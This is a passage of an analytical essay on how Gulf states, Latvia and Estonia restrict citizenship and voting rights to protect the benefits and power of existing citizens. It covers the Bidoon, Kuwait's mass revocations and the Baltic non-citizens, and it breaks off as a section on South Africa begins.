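The Bidoon have no nationality, and so no other country to go back to. Their name comes from the Arabic for "without". Many in Kuwait belong to northern tribes whose range crossed what are now the borders with Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Kuwait's Nationality Law of 1959 recognised people as citizens by origin if they had settled there before 1920 and stayed. Townspeople could prove this with birth certificates, travel papers and property documents, but Bedouin herders often had none of these, as the historian Farah al-Naqib has pointed out.

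Kuwait has over 90,000 Bidoon, according to *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026). Population statistics count them as non-nationals, although migration policy cannot explain their presence and there is no obvious country to deport them to. *Members Only* (Sompallie, 2026) describes one of them, a 24-year-old named Fatima, who scored 96% in her school exams, normally enough to study medicine, but could not go to university because of her status.

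The Emirates dealt with many of its own Bidoon by buying them a foreign nationality. In 2008 the Comoros, a poor island state in the Indian Ocean, passed a law that allowed it to sell citizenship. The Emirati government then paid for Comorian passports, tens of thousands by most accounts, and officials described them to Bidoon as a step toward regular status. Few of the recipients had any connection with the islands. A stateless resident who received the passport became a foreign national, who needed a residence permit and could be deported. Ahmed Abdul Khaleq, a Bidoon activist who had lived in the Emirates all his life, received a Comorian passport in 2012, and the authorities deported him to Thailand that July.

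South Africa had done much the same when it made people citizens of Transkei although they had never lived there. But the Bidoon had no citizenship for the Emirates to take away. The Emirates also chose a country that other governments recognised, so its passports were good enough for people to be put on a plane.

### What citizens would have to share

Gulf citizens have little voting power to lose. In the Emirates, the rulers select the voters, who elect only half of an advisory council. Gulf citizenship is valuable mainly for its state benefits, which in the richer monarchies have included housing grants, subsidised services and secure public jobs. Oman Observer reports that 83.5% of employed GCC nationals work for the government. In Kuwait, citizens make up 14.2% of all workers but 74.7% of government employees.

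Suppose a state divides a fixed sum equally among C citizens, then naturalizes E foreign residents with the same entitlement. Each original citizen's payment falls to C ÷ (C + E) of its former value. If every resident becomes a citizen, that fraction equals the original citizens' share of the population. In Qatar, where citizens are 12% of residents, a benefit of $10,000 a year would then fall to $1,200.

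| State | Value left if all foreign residents join | Value left if one in ten joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar | 12% | 58% |
| Emirates | 13% | 60% |
| Kuwait | 30% | 81% |
| Bahrain | 47% | 90% |
| Saudi Arabia | 56% | 93% |
| Oman | 57% | 93% |

Unlike swamping, this loss does not depend on whether or how the newcomers vote. In Qatar and the Emirates, naturalising even one foreign resident in ten would cost each citizen about 40% of the benefit.

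The calculation overstates how much of their total income citizens would lose, because not all of that income comes from the state. If half does, and the other half stays the same, full sharing in Qatar would leave a citizen with 56% of their former income. The calculation also treats the budget as fixed, though foreign workers help produce the wealth that pays for it, and the state could tax them if it naturalised them.

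Governments could also grant secure residence without a share of these benefits, or grant a vote while protecting existing entitlements, but citizens might not trust that protection to last. If Qatar's foreign residents could vote and were fairly evenly split on a proposal, they could still pass it against the votes of every citizen. Nearly all of the foreign residents would have a reason to support sharing the state's wealth equally.

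Exclusion also benefits rulers and employers. A ruler who secures loyalty through jobs and grants can be more generous when few people qualify. Employers get workers who find it hard to bargain, because they can lose both their job and their home over a dispute.

### "Demographic imbalance"

Gulf governments usually describe the issue as demographic and cultural. Arab Times' *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million, making up 54.2% of population* describes policies to correct "demographic and workforce imbalances", mainly by replacing foreign workers with citizens. In 2008 Majeed al-Alawi, then Bahrain's labour minister, expressed the cultural fear much more bluntly, warning that foreign workers were a greater danger to the Gulf than a nuclear bomb.

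Yet the same governments keep admitting more foreign workers. Kuwait's foreign population grew by 7.4% in 2025, while the number of citizens fell slightly, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait records rise in population, with surge in expat numbers*. Citizens make up less than a quarter of the GCC's workforce, so replacing most foreigners would shut down much of the economy. The governments therefore accept large numbers of foreigners as residents but don't let enough of them become citizens to outnumber the existing ones.

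Fear for the national culture does not explain very well who gets citizenship. A child raised in Kuwait by a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father is about as assimilated as a newcomer can be, yet usually cannot inherit the mother's citizenship. Officials have also described other Arabs, even fellow citizens, as alien. In March 2025, while defending a campaign to strip people of their citizenship, Kuwait's interior minister, Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah, said that people "alien to Kuwaiti society" in language and temperament had hijacked the country over the previous 40 or 50 years.

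### Qatar gives up its elections

Qatar distinguishes between original citizens, whose families settled there before 1930, and naturalised ones. Many naturalised citizens come from tribes with historical ties to Saudi Arabia, including the Al Murrah. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* recounts that some Qataris questioned these tribes' loyalty when Saudi Arabia and its allies blockaded Qatar in 2017.

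In 2021 Qatar held its first election for the Shura Council, a legislative body with limited powers. Voters chose 30 of the 45 members and the emir appointed the rest. Under Law 6 of 2021, original citizens could vote, but naturalised citizens could do so only if they had a Qatari grandfather born in the country. Only original citizens could stand (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Protect citizens' political rights and restore election of Shura Council members*). The law kept some members of the Al Murrah tribe out of the election, and they and others protested.

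The election decided very little. The council could propose laws, approve the budget and recall ministers, but the emir could veto its decisions, according to Al-Monitor's *Qatar votes overwhelmingly to scrap legislative polls* (2024). The excluded citizens were Qataris, and they did not threaten anyone's majority on the scale that the migrant population did. Their protests suggest that they cared more about being treated as second-class citizens than about the council seats.

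The emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, said that electoral competition between families and tribes could divide society, and proposed returning to a fully appointed council. Voters approved his constitutional changes in a November 2024 referendum, with 90.6% of valid votes in favour and a turnout of 84%. The amendments also allowed naturalised citizens to be appointed to the council and to ministerial posts. The referendum was open to adult citizens generally, according to International IDEA's *Qatar* (2024), so people whom the 2021 law had barred from voting in council elections could vote on whether to abolish them. No citizens, original or naturalised, now elect the council, though municipal elections continue.

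### Kuwait's two classes of voter

Kuwaiti elections mattered more, which made control of the electorate worth contesting. Under the constitution, a majority of the National Assembly had to confirm the crown prince, and BTI (2026), a country report on political and economic change, says the assembly could dismiss the prime minister and cabinet members.

The officials who drafted Kuwait's constitution in 1962 discussed the rights of naturalised citizens. The justice minister, Hamoud al-Zaid al-Khaled, accepted equality in trade and education but refused "to hand them our necks so that they govern us". The committee agreed to bar naturalised citizens from standing for office. A law of the same year made them wait 20 years after naturalisation to vote, and in 1986, when the first of them were due to vote, the emir extended the wait to 30 years.

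Members of the ruling family also expanded the electorate when it suited them. To weaken an urban nationalist opposition, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted to become crown prince, had large numbers of Bedouin registered as citizens by origin. The political scientist Jill Crystal, cited in New Lines Magazine, found that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, and their seats from 14 to 23 out of 50. After the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91, the assembly reclassified the children of naturalised citizens as citizens by origin. The Bedouin did not stay loyal, and later became the main part of the parliamentary opposition.

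Some long-established urban families said that forgers and secret dual nationals had taken over the citizenry. The charge of forgery was partly true. According to one story the magazine heard, a stateless shepherd gave an official three sheep and received the citizenship file of a man nobody could find, with the shepherd's photograph replacing the original. Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah took up the complaint when he came to power in December 2023. He dissolved the assembly in February 2024, and in May he dissolved its newly elected successor and suspended parts of the constitution.

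### The revocations since 2024

The campaign began in March 2024, when Kuwait withdrew citizenship from eleven people. The government opened a hotline for citizens to report forgers and dual nationals, and later authorised DNA tests to check claims of descent. But most of the people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. Between December 2024 and February 2025 alone, 31,703 women lost the nationality they had received through marriage to Kuwaiti men. Many had given up another nationality to get it.

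Counts of the people affected vary. The interior minister said in August 2025 that the number was close to 50,000. The Newsroom Initiative, which monitors decrees in the official gazette, had recorded 71,059 cases, or 4.6% of citizens, by 15 April 2026 (ADHRB, *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*, 2026). Later decrees named another 2,193 people in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and at least 415 in October (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026). The most recent decision, covering 33 people, appeared on 6 December 2026 (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). Adding these later cases to the Newsroom Initiative's count gives at least 73,700, and the sum may omit other batches.

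It also omits most dependants, who lose their nationality along with the person named. An academic interviewed by New Lines Magazine estimated the total at 250,000 to 300,000 people, and Stockwood gives the same range. That would be a sixth to a fifth of all citizens.

Official population figures do not show a loss that large. The number of citizens grew by about 28,500 a year in 2022 and 2023, according to GLMM's *Kuwait*. It grew by about 20,000 in 2024 and fell by about 5,000 in 2025, leaving about 42,000 fewer citizens than if the earlier growth had continued. Either the statistics still count most of the dependants as citizens, or the higher estimate is too high.

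According to Stockwood, people stripped of Kuwaiti nationality hand in their documents, receive a temporary stateless identity paper and have about a year to recover or acquire another nationality. This is practically impossible for those whose families have been Kuwaiti for two or three generations. Without valid identification, they lose access to bank accounts, healthcare, schools, jobs and pensions. Some groups, such as the foreign wives, have been promised exceptions. One woman of Iraqi origin, born in Kuwait, obtained citizenship in 2002 and waited 20 years for political rights, but lost her nationality just as she was due to receive them.

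Saving money is a weak explanation for the campaign, because in the equal-sharing calculation, removing 73,700 people raises everyone else's benefit by only about 5%. A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that the real target was Kuwaiti democracy. The legal changes fit that explanation better than the revocations do. An amended law now lets only citizens by origin vote or stand for parliament, and descendants of naturalised citizens inherit naturalised status indefinitely. Most naturalised Kuwaitis are Bedouin, so if the assembly ever returns, the opposition will have lost many of its voters. But a large share of the revocations fell on foreign-born wives, who were not an organised voting bloc, and one young Bedouin told the magazine that the campaign was not aimed at his community. The emir's stated wish to return the country to "its native people" probably explains much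 of the campaign.

### Bahrain and the charge of importing voters

Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are generally thought to be Shia, though no census since 1941 has published the split. Opposition groups say the government has for decades naturalised Sunnis from Jordan, Syria, Yemen and Pakistan, many of them recruits to the police and army, to shrink the Shia majority. The government denies any sectarian purpose and says it follows the nationality law.

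Reversing that majority would take a great many new citizens. If 60% of voters were Shia and everyone voted by sect, the government would have to add 20 Sunni voters for every 100 existing voters just to produce a tie. Far fewer could change the result in a close district, but the government also had simpler methods. Al-Wefaq, the main Shia party, won most of the votes in 2010 but only 18 of the 40 seats in the elected chamber, partly because of how the government had drawn the districts. The king appoints a second chamber of equal size, and a court dissolved al-Wefaq in 2016.

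There are no published figures on naturalisation by sect, so nobody outside the government can say how far the balance has moved. The government would have reason to naturalise some of these men just to recruit loyal soldiers, whatever the effect on elections. Kuwait's experience with the Bedouin suggests that the children of voters naturalised for their loyalty may not be loyal themselves.

### What the reforms change

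Several Gulf states have loosened kafala. Bahrain let workers change jobs without their employer's consent in 2009, under al-Alawi, who by then was comparing sponsorship to slavery. Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers and in 2020 stopped requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs. Saudi Arabia made it easier for many private-sector workers to change jobs in 2021, but excluded domestic workers. These reforms weaken an individual employer's hold over a worker, but the worker's residence permit still depends on having a job.

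Domestic workers have usually gained least. They live in their employers' homes, where inspectors rarely go. Kuwait alone has 883,300 domestic workers, 27% of its workforce. Kuwait has also tightened its restrictions, and since July 2025 has required foreign workers in the private sector to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

Wealthier foreigners can increasingly stay without a sponsor. The Emirates has issued renewable "golden" visas of up to ten years since 2019, and Saudi Arabia sells a premium residence permit that can be permanent. Al-Monitor reported in October 2026 that Kuwait was trying to attract rich foreign residents while stripping its own people of citizenship. Such visas make residence more secure without diluting what citizens have, because holders get no vote and no claim to citizens' benefits.

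The United Arab Emirates went a little further in 2021, when it opened citizenship to selected investors, doctors, scientists and artists. A ruler's court or another official body has to nominate them, and they cannot apply on their own, so the state can choose each new citizen and keep the total as small as it likes.

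## Latvia and Estonia: restoring the pre-1940 citizenry

Most of the people Latvia and Estonia excluded from the electorate after 1991 had been voting there until then. As Soviet citizens, they could vote in the 1990 elections to the Supreme Councils, the interim parliaments that led both republics to independence, and in the March 1991 votes on independence. Those parliaments then restored the citizenship of the pre-war republics, which left about a third of Estonia's residents and more than a quarter of Latvia's without a vote in national elections.

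### A state that had never legally ended

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 under threat of force. Germany occupied them from 1941 to 1944, and then Soviet rule returned. The United States and many other Western governments never recognised the annexation. In 1991 the Baltic governments likewise based their law on the view that the republics founded in 1918 had continued to exist under occupation, so the three countries were restoring their independence rather than seceding.

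Under this doctrine of legal continuity, Latvia and Estonia were restored states that already had citizens, namely the people who had held citizenship in June 1940 and their descendants. A new state, by contrast, has to choose its first citizens and usually includes everyone who lives there. On this view, Soviet-era settlers were immigrants whom an occupying power had let in, and they had no automatic claim to citizenship. Whether unlawful settlement is a good reason to deny someone the vote decades later is a separate question.

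The basic rule did not mention ethnicity. About 80,000 non-Estonians became Estonian citizens under it, according to Järve and Poleshchuk's *Report on Citizenship Law* (2019), while ethnic Estonians whose families had arrived after 1940 had to naturalise. But both countries made naturalisation easier for their own ethnic group. Estonia at first exempted ethnic Estonians from its language test, and 25,293 people used the exemption. Latvia changed its law in 1995 so that resident ethnic Latvians and Livs, a small indigenous people, could become citizens by registering. Legal continuity cannot explain these privileges, because an ethnic Latvian whose family had never been citizens of the pre-war republic had no better claim under it than a Russian in the same position.

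Järve and Poleshchuk say that Estonia's new leaders saw the number of non-Estonians as a threat to the nation and used citizenship to limit the settlers' political power. The legal argument was probably sincere, but it was also politically convenient.

### A national minority and a local majority

Non-Estonians grew from around 10% of Estonia's population in 1940 to 38.5% in the 1989 Soviet census. In Latvia, ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of the population before the war to 52% in 1989. Many people in these minorities descended from pre-war citizens, so fewer people lacked citizenship than these figures suggest. Non-citizens were a minority nationally in both countries. Latvia had approximately 715,000 in 1991, about 27% of its residents, and Estonia had nearly half a million in 1992, or 32%.

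Non-citizens were a large majority in some towns, such as Narva, an industrial town on Estonia's border with Russia. Ethnic Estonians were only about 4% of Narva's residents in 1989. The Soviet authorities had kept most of the pre-war inhabitants from returning after the war, so few residents were descended from a citizen of 1940.

Ethnic Latvians were a minority in each of Latvia's seven largest cities, but non-citizens were not necessarily a majority there. In 2020, Riga, Daugavpils and Liepāja had 41.3% of the country's population and 62.3% of its non-citizens, so non-citizens were about one and a half times as common there as nationally. If they were equally concentrated in 1991, they made up about 40% of the three cities' residents. With the vote, they could still have decided who ran a city whenever its citizens were divided.

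The independence votes of March 1991 suggest that settlers and existing citizens were far from voting as opposing blocs. About 74% of voters in Latvia and 78% in Estonia voted yes. If every ethnic Latvian and Estonian voter did so, and turnout was the same in all groups, then about 45% of the other voters in Latvia and 42% in Estonia also voted for independence. These other voters included minority families with pre-war citizenship, who may have been keener on independence than the settlers. Some settlers also had reason to expect citizenship, since Latvia's main independence movement, the Popular Front, had supported it for long-term residents who tied their future to the country.

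### Estonia's first electorate

In February 1992 Estonia's Supreme Council brought back the Citizenship Act of 1938. Residents who were not citizens under it could naturalise if they knew Estonian, had lived in the country for two years and then waited one more year after applying. The council counted residence only from 30 March 1990, so nobody could complete the ordinary procedure before 30 March 1993. The law specifying the language requirements came into force only in February 1993.

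Estonia meanwhile held a constitutional referendum and its first parliamentary election in 1992. The electoral roll fell by 40%, from 1,144,309 people for the independence vote to 689,319 for the constitutional referendum. Every member of the parliament elected that September was an ethnic Estonian. The excluded residents thus had no vote on the constitution or on the first laws that set the terms of their naturalisation.

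Non-citizens could vote in local elections but not stand in them, so in Narva they could elect only citizens to the council. The constitution also barred them from joining political parties.

Estonia's new Citizenship Act of 1995 required five years' residence on a permanent permit, but exempted people who had settled before July 1990. It also added a test on the constitution and made the language test harder. Naturalisations fell from 22,773 in 1996 to 8,124 in 1997. Up to 2001, more than two fifths of the people naturalised were ethnic Estonians or people who had registered their support for the pro-independence Congress of Estonia in 1990. Neither group had to take the language test.

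### Latvia's windows

Latvia began in much the same way, with a Supreme Council resolution on 15 October 1991 that restored the pre-war citizenry (Dimitrovs, 2016, *'Non-citizens' of Latvia*). Some of the people it left out had voted in the council's election eighteen months earlier. The resolution's title referred to "fundamental principles" of naturalisation, but Latvia had no working procedure until after the 1993 parliamentary election.

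In June 1994 the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, first passed a citizenship bill that would have put an annual quota on some naturalisations. President Guntis Ulmanis sent it back after European organisations criticised it. The version that became law in July replaced the quota with a timetable of "windows", set out in Article 14 of the *Law on Citizenship*.

| From 1 January | Who could now apply |
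| --- | --- |
| 1996 | People born in Latvia, aged 16 to 20 |
| 1997 | People born in Latvia, aged up to 25 |
| 1998 | People born in Latvia, aged up to 30 |
| 1999 | People born in Latvia, aged up to 40 |
| 2000 | Everyone else born in Latvia |
| 2001 | People who had arrived as children |
| 2002 | People who had arrived by the age of 30 |
| 2003 | Everyone else |

A person who had moved to Latvia at 35 would have had to wait through the elections of 1995, 1998 and 2002 before applying. The timetable let the young and locally born apply first, and they were the most likely to know Latvian. Some people could apply out of turn, including graduates of Latvian-language schools and those married to a citizen for at least ten years.

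Applicants needed five years' residence, a legal income and a good command of Latvian, and had to know the constitution, the national anthem and the country's history. The law barred former KGB staff and informants, most Soviet soldiers who had settled in Latvia after leaving the army, and people who had worked against independence through the Communist Party or certain allied groups after 13 January 1991. It also required any amendment that sped up the timetable to wait at least a year before taking effect.

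In 1995 the Saeima gave the remaining former Soviet citizens a separate legal status, that of "non-citizen". Non-citizens received a Latvian passport and could live in the country without a residence permit, but they could not vote, even in local elections, or hold certain public posts. Latvia's Constitutional Court later described them as neither citizens, nor foreigners, nor stateless persons, though Amnesty International and others considered them stateless in practice. Their children usually inherited the status.

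Only about 3,000 people a year naturalised in 1996 and 1997. In June 1998 the Saeima abolished the windows and let parents register children born after 21 August 1991 as citizens without a test. Opponents forced a referendum on repealing the changes. On 3 October 1998, 53.9% of voters rejected repeal on a turnout of 69%. The easier rules took effect in November.

Only citizens could vote in the referendum, so existing citizens chose to admit more people. But about 22% of citizens were not ethnically Latvian. If turnout was equal across groups and more than about 68% of these minority citizens voted against repeal, then most ethnic Latvian voters must have wanted to keep the windows. Minority opposition was quite likely that high, given how many minority citizens had relatives or neighbours without citizenship. The minority citizens already admitted under the 1940 rule may therefore have decided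 whether others could become citizens more quickly.

Naturalisations rose from 4,439 in 1998 to 12,427 in 1999, so the windows had been preventing some people from naturalising. But the 1999 figure was still only about 2% of non-citizens.

Parliament ended the inheritance of non-citizen status for children born in Latvia from 1 January 2020. They become citizens automatically unless their parents choose another nationality for them. A reform in 2013 had already made it easier to register newborns as citizens, and the share of non-citizens' babies registered as Latvian citizens rose from 52% to 82%, according to the Latvian human rights group LCHR. Few families therefore needed the 2020 change. In 2014, non-citizen couples had only 333 children and registered 59 of them as non-citizens.

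### Lithuania's choice

Lithuania also held that it was restoring a state that had never legally ended, but it offered citizenship to every legal permanent resident, a policy that became known as the "zero option". Kūris (2010), in *Report on Lithuania*, explains that a 1989 law gave these residents two years to decide whether they wanted citizenship. Legal continuity therefore did not require Latvia and Estonia to exclude anybody.

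The most common explanation is that Lithuania had a much smaller minority population. The table shows how cohesively the minorities would have had to vote to defeat the majority choice of a titular nation (the group the country is named after) that split 60–40, assuming equal turnout. The last column comes from a 1993 survey that Järve and Poleshchuk cite.

| Country | Titular nation, 1989 | Everyone else | Margin needed by everyone else | Support for limiting citizenship to pre-1940 citizens' descendants |
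| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latvia | 52.0% | 48.0% | 22 points | 52% |
| Estonia | 61.5% | 38.5% | 32 points | 44% |
| Lithuania | 79.6% | 20.4% | 78 points | 12% |

The countries rank in the same order in every column. Latvia had the largest minority, put the tightest limits on the pace of naturalisation, and never gave non-citizens the right to vote in local elections. In Lithuania, Russians and Poles each made up less than a tenth of the population, and they would have had to vote together almost unanimously to have the same influence.

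But three countries are a small sample, and Lithuania differed in other ways. Vilnius, now its capital, had belonged to Poland for most of the interwar period, so a strict pre-war rule would have raised awkward questions about long-established families in the east. Kūris says the zero option made these questions less acute. Lithuania also passed its law while still under Soviet rule, when excluding Soviet citizens would have been riskier, whereas Latvia and Estonia made their choices after Moscow had recognised their independence.

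Kazakhstan gave citizenship to all permanent residents when it became independent, even though Kazakhs were only about 40% of its population in 1989 and Russians were almost as numerous. This suggests that the size of a minority doesn't explain exclusion by itself. Unlike Latvia and Estonia, Kazakhstan had no pre-Soviet citizenry to restore. A large minority probably made exclusion attractive to Latvians and Estonians, and legal continuity gave them a way to justify it to other governments.

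### Pressure from outside

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) appointed its first High Commissioner on National Minorities, the Dutch diplomat Max van der Stoel, at the end of 1992. Sarv (2002) follows his office's recommendations to Estonia from 1993 to 2001. The most dangerous moment came in the summer of 1993, when parliament passed a law requiring non-citizens to apply for residence permits and many feared expulsion. Narva and nearby Sillamäe held referendums in July, and large majorities of those voting chose territorial autonomy. A national minority that is also a local majority can threaten to break away even if it could never win a national election. Van der Stoel mediated, parliament softened the law, and the towns accepted a court ruling that the referendums were invalid.

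The European Union could also offer membership. In 1997 the European Commission told both countries to speed up naturalisation, and recommended opening membership talks with Estonia but not yet with Latvia. The following year Latvia abolished the "windows" that limited when noncitizens could apply for naturalisation. Russia had pressed for those amendments and enlisted EU support, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Latvia Eases Naturalization of Nonnative Population*. In December 1998 Estonia let stateless parents obtain citizenship for children born there, and in 2016 it made citizenship automatic for the newborns of stateless parents.

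These organisations mostly asked for easier naturalisation and did not insist on a zero option. Latvia also resisted repeated recommendations to let non-citizens vote in local elections. Järve and Poleshchuk write that outside advice stopped shaping Estonia's citizenship debate once the country joined the EU in 2004.

The European Court of Human Rights has given Latvia considerable freedom in deciding whom to naturalise. In *Petropavlovskis v. Latvia* (2015), the applicant had campaigned against a reform that increased teaching in Latvian at minority schools. He had passed the naturalisation tests, but the government refused him citizenship on grounds of loyalty. The court unanimously rejected his complaint, reasoning that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to a particular nationality and that the refusal had not stopped him from protesting.

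Savickis and others, decided in June 2022, concerned Latvia's practice of counting years worked in other Soviet republics towards the pensions of citizens but not those of non-citizens. The European Court of Human Rights upheld this by ten votes to seven. The majority accepted that a restored state could avoid endorsing an occupier's immigration policy after the fact, and noted that the applicants could have naturalised. The court had ruled against Latvia in a similar case in 2009, so its judges have disagreed about how far the history of occupation can justify unequal treatment. Neither case decided whether long-term residents have a right to vote.

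### How the numbers fell

Both countries now have far fewer non-citizens, but many of those who left the group did not become Latvian or Estonian citizens. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Baltics* reports that Latvia naturalised nearly 150,000 people from 1995 to about 2019, when 237,759 non-citizens remained. The table also includes Järve and Poleshchuk's figures for Estonia and counts of Russian citizens living in each country.

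| | Latvia, 1991 to about 2019 | Estonia, 1992 to 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-citizens at the start | 715,000 | about 495,000 |
| Non-citizens at the end | 238,000 | 78,000 |
| Fall | 477,000 | 417,000 |
| Naturalised | 150,000 (31% of the fall) | 163,000 (39%) |
| Russian citizens resident in the country | 49,000 (10%) | 90,000 (22%) |
| Remainder, mostly deaths and emigration | 278,000 (58%) | 164,000 (39%) |

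The last two rows are approximate. The remainder includes some people who took Russian passports and have since died or left, and some Russian citizens in the table were never non-citizens. The Latvian count of Russian citizens is also from a few years later. Still, in Latvia death and emigration probably reduced the group more than naturalisation did.

A former Estonian minister had hoped that about a third of non-Estonians would become citizens, a third would stay as Russian citizens, and at least a third would leave. By 2000 the number of non-Estonians had fallen by 27%. Of the original group, 29% had become Estonian citizens and 14% had become Russian citizens. He had not foreseen that so many would stay for decades without any citizenship.

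Many non-citizens in Latvia could have applied for citizenship but chose not to. In a 2003 survey by Latvia's Naturalisation Board, 34% of non-citizens said they deserved citizenship automatically, 26% were waiting for easier rules, and 26% found travel to other former Soviet countries easier without it. Fewer, 23.5%, were worried about the language test. Naturalisations peaked at 19,169 in 2005, the year after Latvia joined the EU. They fell to 6,826 in 2007, when non-citizens gained visa-free travel in most of the EU and so had less reason to want a citizen's passport.

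*From immigrants to (non-)citizens* reports a later survey in which 227 of the 369 non-citizens did not plan to naturalise. The public broadcaster LSM reported in February 2024 that Latvia and Estonia had the lowest naturalisation rates in the EU. These refusals don't prove that the tests were fair, because people may not bother with a test they expect to fail, or may find it humiliating, as 18% of those in the 2003 survey did.

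### Estonia narrows the local vote

Estonian residents with undetermined or Russian citizenship could vote in local elections for more than thirty years. On 26 March 2025, parliament voted 93 to 7 to amend the constitution and limit local voting to citizens of Estonia and other EU countries. Citizens of Russia, Belarus and all other non-EU countries lost the vote immediately, while people with undetermined citizenship could vote one last time, in October 2025.

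Rünne notes in *Right to free elections* that the first draft would have kept the vote for stateless residents and citizens of NATO countries. Parliament removed both provisions before passing the measure. Liia Hänni, who helped draft the 1992 constitution, opposed using it to restrict voting rights. Ülle Madise, the official who reviews whether laws are constitutional, also had reservations.

Supporters' main argument was security. Rait Maruste, a former chief justice, pointed out on Verfassungsblog that local councils influence schooling and take part in the electoral college that can choose the president. He considered it untenable to let citizens of a state that parliament had declared a sponsor of terrorism share in these decisions. Bernhard Homa replied by asking whether a government's acts can justify changing the rights of its citizens abroad. A Russian passport is weak evidence of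 loyalty to the Russian government, especially if its holder took it in the 1990s because no other country had offered one. The security argument is weaker still for stateless residents, though Maruste said many had stayed stateless to keep easy access to both Russia and the EU.

The council of Kohtla-Järve challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court, partly because it came less than a year before an election. The court dismissed the petition in October 2025, nine days before polling day. According to ERR News, the court reasoned that amending the constitution requires such broad support in parliament that the result is likely to reflect a wide consensus rather than one party's interest. But only citizens elect parliament, so this consensus shows little about what the people losing their vote wanted.

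Russian-speaking voters remained part of city politics after the election of 19 October 2025. The Centre Party, which most of them have long supported, again won the most seats in Tallinn, though not a majority. Many of its voters were already Estonian citizens, and stateless residents could still vote. At the next local elections, due in 2029, the roughly 60,000 stateless residents will also be unable to vote unless they naturalise first.

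### How Russian-speaking citizens voted in Latvia

Non-citizens could not vote in Latvia's 1993 election. According to the political scientist Potapkins (2026), two groups representing Russian speakers won seats in the 100-seat parliament. Harmony for Latvia, which accepted the restored state, won 13, and Equal Rights, most of whose founders had opposed independence, won seven.

Under a zero option, if non-citizens had been 27% of voters and all of them had backed these two groups, the groups would have won roughly 42 seats. With 80% of the non-citizens' votes, they would have won roughly 36. Either result would have fallen short of a majority but been enough to block constitutional amendments, which need two thirds of the votes. It would also have made it much harder to form a government without these groups while Latvia was negotiating the withdrawal of Russian troops and setting its course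 toward NATO. The exclusion probably did more to let ethnic Latvians make these early decisions alone than to save them from being regularly outvoted.

Russian-speaking citizens later came close to forming a bloc. Harmony's alliance won 28% of the vote and 31 seats in 2011, more than any other party. Almost 35% of Latvian citizens speak Russian at home, according to a recent survey. If the share was similar in 2011 and turnout was equal, Harmony could have won up to four fifths of Russian speakers' votes. In 2018 it fell to 19.8% and 23 seats but still came first. The other parties formed coalitions without it after both elections, but its leader, Nils Ušakovs, was mayor of Riga from 2009 to 2019.

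Ethnic groups were most united on language. In February 2012 Latvia held a referendum on making Russian a second official language, and 25% of voters supported it. Ethnic minorities were somewhat under 30% of citizens, so the great majority of minority voters must have voted yes, unless many ethnic Latvians did too. The proposal failed because ethnic Latvians were at least as united against it.

The bloc broke up after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Harmony condemned the invasion, lost much of its support and fell below the 5% needed to enter parliament. A newer party, For Stability!, won 11 seats that year. Before the October 2026 election, four parties were competing for Russian-speaking voters. Re:Baltica's *Agrāk draugi, tagad* (2026) describes former allies calling each other traitors.

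Most of these votes went to two parties. Latvia First won 13.1% and the Sovereign Power/Young Latvians alliance 11.8%, according to Daily Baltic's *United List wins Latvia’s election as coalition talks begin* (2026). For Stability! and Harmony won no seats. The political scientist Jānis Ikstens, cited in Daily Baltic's *Russian-speaking voters split between LPV and Stepaņenko’s coalition* (2026), said that Latvia First attracted the more moderate Russian speakers and the alliance the more radical ones. Latvia First and the alliance together hold 32 seats. The governing United List won 41, and OSW Centre for Eastern Studies' *Latvian parliamentary election* (2026) expected it to form a coalition with the National Alliance, New Unity or both.

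The two parties together won 24.9% of the vote, well below the 35% of citizens who speak Russian at home, even though some ethnic Latvians voted for them too. In LA.LV's *Tur jau bija arī ne tikai krievvalodīgais vēlētājs* (2026), the journalist Anita Daukšte said that ethnic Latvians had "definitely" voted for the alliance's leader, Jūlija Stepaņenko. Many Russian speakers must therefore have chosen other parties or not voted. Turnout was a record low of about 52%, and the historian Gatis Krūmiņš thought that people who do not speak Latvian were prominent among the non-voters.

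Party totals may understate how much these voters agree. Re:Baltica found that the four rival parties made similar complaints that Latvia was neglecting its own people while sending money to Ukraine, that sanctions were hurting the country, and that the Russian language was losing ground. These voters would probably vote together again on the status of Russian. But Harmony's collapse shows that the war in Ukraine divides Russian speakers, and since 2022 no party has united them as Harmony once did.

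## How South Africa's white minority accepted majority rule

On 2 February 1990, less than six years after South Africa's three-chamber parliament first sat, President F.W. de Klerk gave up trying to govern without African consent. He lifted the ban on the ANC and offered to negotiate a new constitution. Whites were then roughly an eighth of the population, so equal suffrage was almost certain to end their control of the government. Their leaders agreed to talk because refusing had become more damaging and losing power looked less dangerous than before. They also expected to have a veto, but they later failed to get one.

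### What had changed by 1990

Since the mid-1980s the government had controlled the townships mainly with soldiers, detentions and emergency decrees. These measures kept it in office but did not restore the local councils that residents had rejected. Most homeland administrations were breaking down too.

In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. South Africa then had to export more than it imported to pay its creditors, and output per head fell over the decade. The US Congress added trade sanctions in 1986. Van Nieuwkerk's *From Confrontation To Democracy* treats foreign pressure as secondary to conditions inside the country, where the economy could not meet the demands that apartheid placed on it. Foreign and domestic pressure are hard to separate, because the banks were reacting to the township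 revolt as well as to campaigners abroad.

The end of the Cold War made an ANC victory less frightening to white South Africans. White governments had long argued that it would hand the country to Moscow. By early 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa, and the Berlin Wall had been down for three months. The ANC had also lost much of its outside backing and had no realistic prospect of defeating the South African army.

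### A referendum on negotiating

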